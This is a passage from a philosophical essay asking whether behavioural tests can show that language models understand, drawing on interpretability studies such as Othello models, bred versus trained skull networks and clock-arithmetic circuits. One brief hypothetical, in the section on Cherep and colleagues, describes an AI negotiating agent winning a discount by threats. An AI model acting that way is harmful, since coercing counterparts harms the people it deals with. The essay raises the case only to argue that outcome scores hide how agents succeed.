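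Yetman relies on two experiments in which the questions were new. In the first, researchers trained a small language model on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. After training on a full range of games, it chose a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained it again on records that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, and tested it on games of every kind. It still chose a legal move 99.98 per cent of the time, though many of the positions could not have appeared in its training.

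In the second experiment, the researchers showed a model sixty numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. The model might have memorised the standard codes, so the researchers also gave every colour a new code while keeping the relations between the colours. The model did just as well, at 36 per cent. When they shuffled the codes at random, the figure fell to 13 per cent. A model that had only memorised pairs of codes and names should have done no better with the first rearrangement than with the random one.

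Someone might reply that a table can handle new questions by finding the nearest match. A translation program that has stored "kitten" but not "kitty" could match the two words by their shared letters and print *chaton* for both. Yetman answers that such a program compares the new word with stored descriptions of features, which already count as representations. That seems right, but it means a program needs very little to have representations, since matching letters is closer to what Block's machine does than to reasoning about cats.

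The Othello model's knowledge was also less tidy than its score suggests. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports that later investigators found a large collection of local rules inside the model. One rule applies only if a player has just moved to a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares are occupied. A person would learn one rule for capturing pieces and use it all over the board. The model therefore lacks the single method we would expect of someone who understood the game, although it is not a table of games either. Block's "richness" would need to be a matter of degree to cover such a case, and he never said how much richness is needed for thought.

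Companies rarely publish their training data, so it is often hard to know whether a question is new to a model. A proof that nobody had written before avoids this problem, because a model can't have retrieved it whole. In November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude may have retrieved many parts of the proof, and Alpöge guided the approach until, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove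 the Riemann Hypothesis*, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But human mathematicians also work with known results and with colleagues, and combining known results into a new proof is different from looking up an answer.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to check that another system would respond to all of them in the same way. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by studying networks that each draw only one picture. Each network takes the two coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour of that point. If we feed in every point, the resulting picture shows everything the network does.

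One of their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw fifteen pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program made small random changes to the networks that generated them to produce the next fifteen. Users had found symmetrical patterns and then something like a face before one of them arrived at a skull, which nobody had set out to draw.

The researchers then took a second network with the same layout as the first, gave its connections random strengths, and trained it to match the first network's colour at every point. They used the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the connections a little to reduce the error. The second skull looks the same as the first.

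Each unit inside these networks also responds to every point, so the researchers could display its activity as a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units show a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organisation "unified", because each regularity appears once, and "factored", because separate features stay separate. They call the trained network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled".

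They also changed the strength of one connection at a time. In the bred network, one such change opens the skull's mouth and another makes it wink. In the trained network, every change smears the picture. The researchers call the trained skull an "imposter", and they suggest that a language model could be one too, answering everything correctly even though its internal workings are disorganised.

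This sounds like Block's argument with a real example. But do the two networks behave alike in every possible situation, as his argument requires?

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a reason to doubt it. They built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of a number, which is the number without its minus sign. It adds together two parts, one that responds only to positive numbers and one that responds only to negative numbers:

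|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

They compared the hand-built network with networks trained on examples from a limited range. Both kinds gave the right answers within that range. Outside it, the hand-built network was still right for every number, but the trained ones did not continue the pattern systematically. Their potential behaviour therefore differed all along, and a behaviourist could have discovered this by testing them on a larger number. The skull networks would also accept points beyond the edge of the picture, and may well draw different things there.

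The skull networks also respond differently to further training. Lehman and Stanley trained them on only part of the picture, first to open the mouth in small steps and then to close it again, and repeated this thirty times. The bred network kept the rest of the face intact. The face drawn by the conventionally trained network gradually broke up, even though the researchers had searched for the settings that would help such networks most. The bred network lost its advantage when the new task had nothing to do with skulls. Both kinds of network did badly when trained to paint an X across one side of the face.

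Whether learning counts as potential behaviour depends on the behaviourist. Ryle's mountaineer was still learning as he walked, and a follower of Ryle can say that two pupils who give the same answers today differ if only one of them can build on the next lesson. He can find that out without looking inside their heads. But changing a single connection by hand alters the inside of the network directly, and no behaviourist has to count the results as behaviour.

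Suppose the networks get no further training and receive only points within the picture. They then behave alike, as far as anyone can tell by looking at the two skulls, but work differently. Behaviourists never denied that this could happen. Dummett imagined a Martian who speaks as we do through a quite different mechanism. Such a pair would refute a behavioural account of intelligence only if one member were intelligent and the other were not, and neither of these networks thinks.

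Kumar and colleagues say that the bred network "knows" the skull is symmetrical and that the trained one doesn't. If that were literally true, the pair might be a counterexample to a behavioural account of knowledge. But they say the difference matters because a network with the right organisation can go on to produce new skulls and learn new things. A behaviourist can agree, because that is a difference in what the networks could do.

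### Adding on a clock

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks with similar designs can learn different ways of doing the kind of addition we use for hours, where 8 + 6 makes 2 because the numbers start again after 12. Both ways place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" method starts at 8 and turns through another six hours to reach 2. The "pizza" method averages the positions of 8 and 6, which gives a point in the direction of 7 o'clock, and then doubles the angle to get 14, which is the same as 2 on a clock.

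A network of either kind gives each possible answer c a score and picks the highest. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) writes the pizza score for the sum of a and b as

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c)),

where k is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle. The clock score has only the second factor. That factor is greatest when c is the right answer, so both methods favour the same answer. The first factor depends on how far apart a and b are. On a clock face, 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre, which points nowhere, and every answer scores zero. Networks that use the pizza method get round this by combining several circles with different spacings.

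There are only 144 such sums on a twelve-hour clock, so anyone could check them all. A clock network and a pizza network that have both mastered the task behave identically if we count only the chosen answer as behaviour, but not if we also count the scores, because the pizza network's scores vary with the gap between the two numbers. A behaviourist has to decide which outputs count, as with Putnam's brain waves. The scores look like behaviour if users are shown them, and more like part of the mechanism if not.

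It is also uncertain how different the mechanisms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders after division by several others. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that the networks compute the same geometrical function and differ only in the intermediate steps. If one person adds a column of figures from the top and another from the bottom, they take different steps, but both can add. A critic who wants to use such a pair of networks against behaviourism must therefore explain why the internal difference matters to having a mind.

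### From mechanism to mind

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think philosophers should begin with what language models plainly do. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that a model answers questions and makes suggestions, that anything that answers a question knows the answer, and that anything that knows something has beliefs. They conclude that the best models understand what they say and have beliefs, desires and intentions. Grzankowski and colleagues note that this defence leaves open whether the models are conscious.

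Cappelen and Dever reject arguments that start from low-level facts about how the models compute. But Block's lookup-table machine also appears to answer questions. Anyone who infers knowledge from answering must either credit that machine with knowledge or explain why it doesn't really answer. The obvious explanation is that it only matches the input to a stored reply and prints it, which is a low-level fact about how the machine computes.

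Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz take the mechanism much more seriously. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they distinguish three levels of understanding by what researchers find inside a network. At the first, the network connects different appearances of one thing. At the second, it connects facts about the world and keeps track of changes. At the third, it has found a principle that links the facts, so it no longer relies on memorising them. A network that has learned to add on a clock seems to reach the third level for that task, whereas a table of the 144 answers does not, even though its output is the same. A behaviourist will reply that the network and the table differ only in how they produce the answers, so this evidence will persuade only people who already think that understanding depends on the mechanism.

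Grzankowski and colleagues examine the claim that a language model can't have a mind because it is "just" multiplying matrices or predicting the next word. They say such an explanation rules out a mental one only if the two compete and the first is better. Usually they don't compete. The activity of a woman's nerve cells can explain why she went to the kitchen, even if she also went because she was thirsty. Predicting the next word can also require reasoning, as in completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Because "it predicts the next word" would explain any output, it doesn't help us foresee which problems a model will solve.

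This is a good answer to objections that apply to every neural network, but not to Block's. He objects that his machine looks everything up, not just that it has a mechanism or that its mechanism is unlike ours. Looking everything up does compete with the claim that the machine works things out. It also implies that a table filled from old text should fail on new questions. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves distinguish "superficial pattern matching" from merely predicting words, and they trace the expectation that a model will fail on altered questions to the pattern matching. They would credit language models with beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, in which a belief is an inner state with the right content and the right causes and effects. They are more cautious about consciousness.

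Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise an objection that would apply even if a language model's answers were perfect. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they hold that her intention determines which. Suppose she thinks it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her remark still seems false, although her listeners would naturally interpret it in the sense that makes it true. They argue that language models don't have such intentions, and that nothing therefore determines what their words mean. They accept that people can still learn true things from the outputs.

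If this is right, a system could reply sensibly to everything without its words meaning anything. The example of Sita makes a strong case that a speaker's intentions matter, but the argument also needs the premise that language models have no intentions. A behaviourist will point out that we find out what Sita meant by asking her, and that we can ask a model too. If the model then talks about wings and calling a wildlife rescuer, he will say that it meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to assume that the model has no intentions in order to answer that these further words are also meaningless. The behaviourist would also need a reason to think that the words reveal an intention.

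Another group of researchers, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), wants better tests of behaviour. They argue in *Position* that the usual scores for AI agents don't show how the agents succeed. For example, two negotiators may win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Similarly, a simple rhythmic controller can make a simulated robot walk about as well as a trained network does. Only the network relies on sensors, so when researchers add noise to them, the robot stumbles under the network but keeps walking under the simple controller. Cherep and colleagues recommend systematically changing an agent's circumstances to reveal such differences, much as Ryle's spectators wondered how the soldier would shoot if the wind strengthened.

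They present their programme as a complement to studying what goes on inside a system, not as a defence of philosophical behaviourism. They also draw a lesson from the history of psychology, that looking only at inputs and outputs limits what we can understand. Their tests could expose a table filled from old text, and could probably tell the two skull networks apart, but no such test could distinguish Block's robot with stored movements from a person whose every response it matched.
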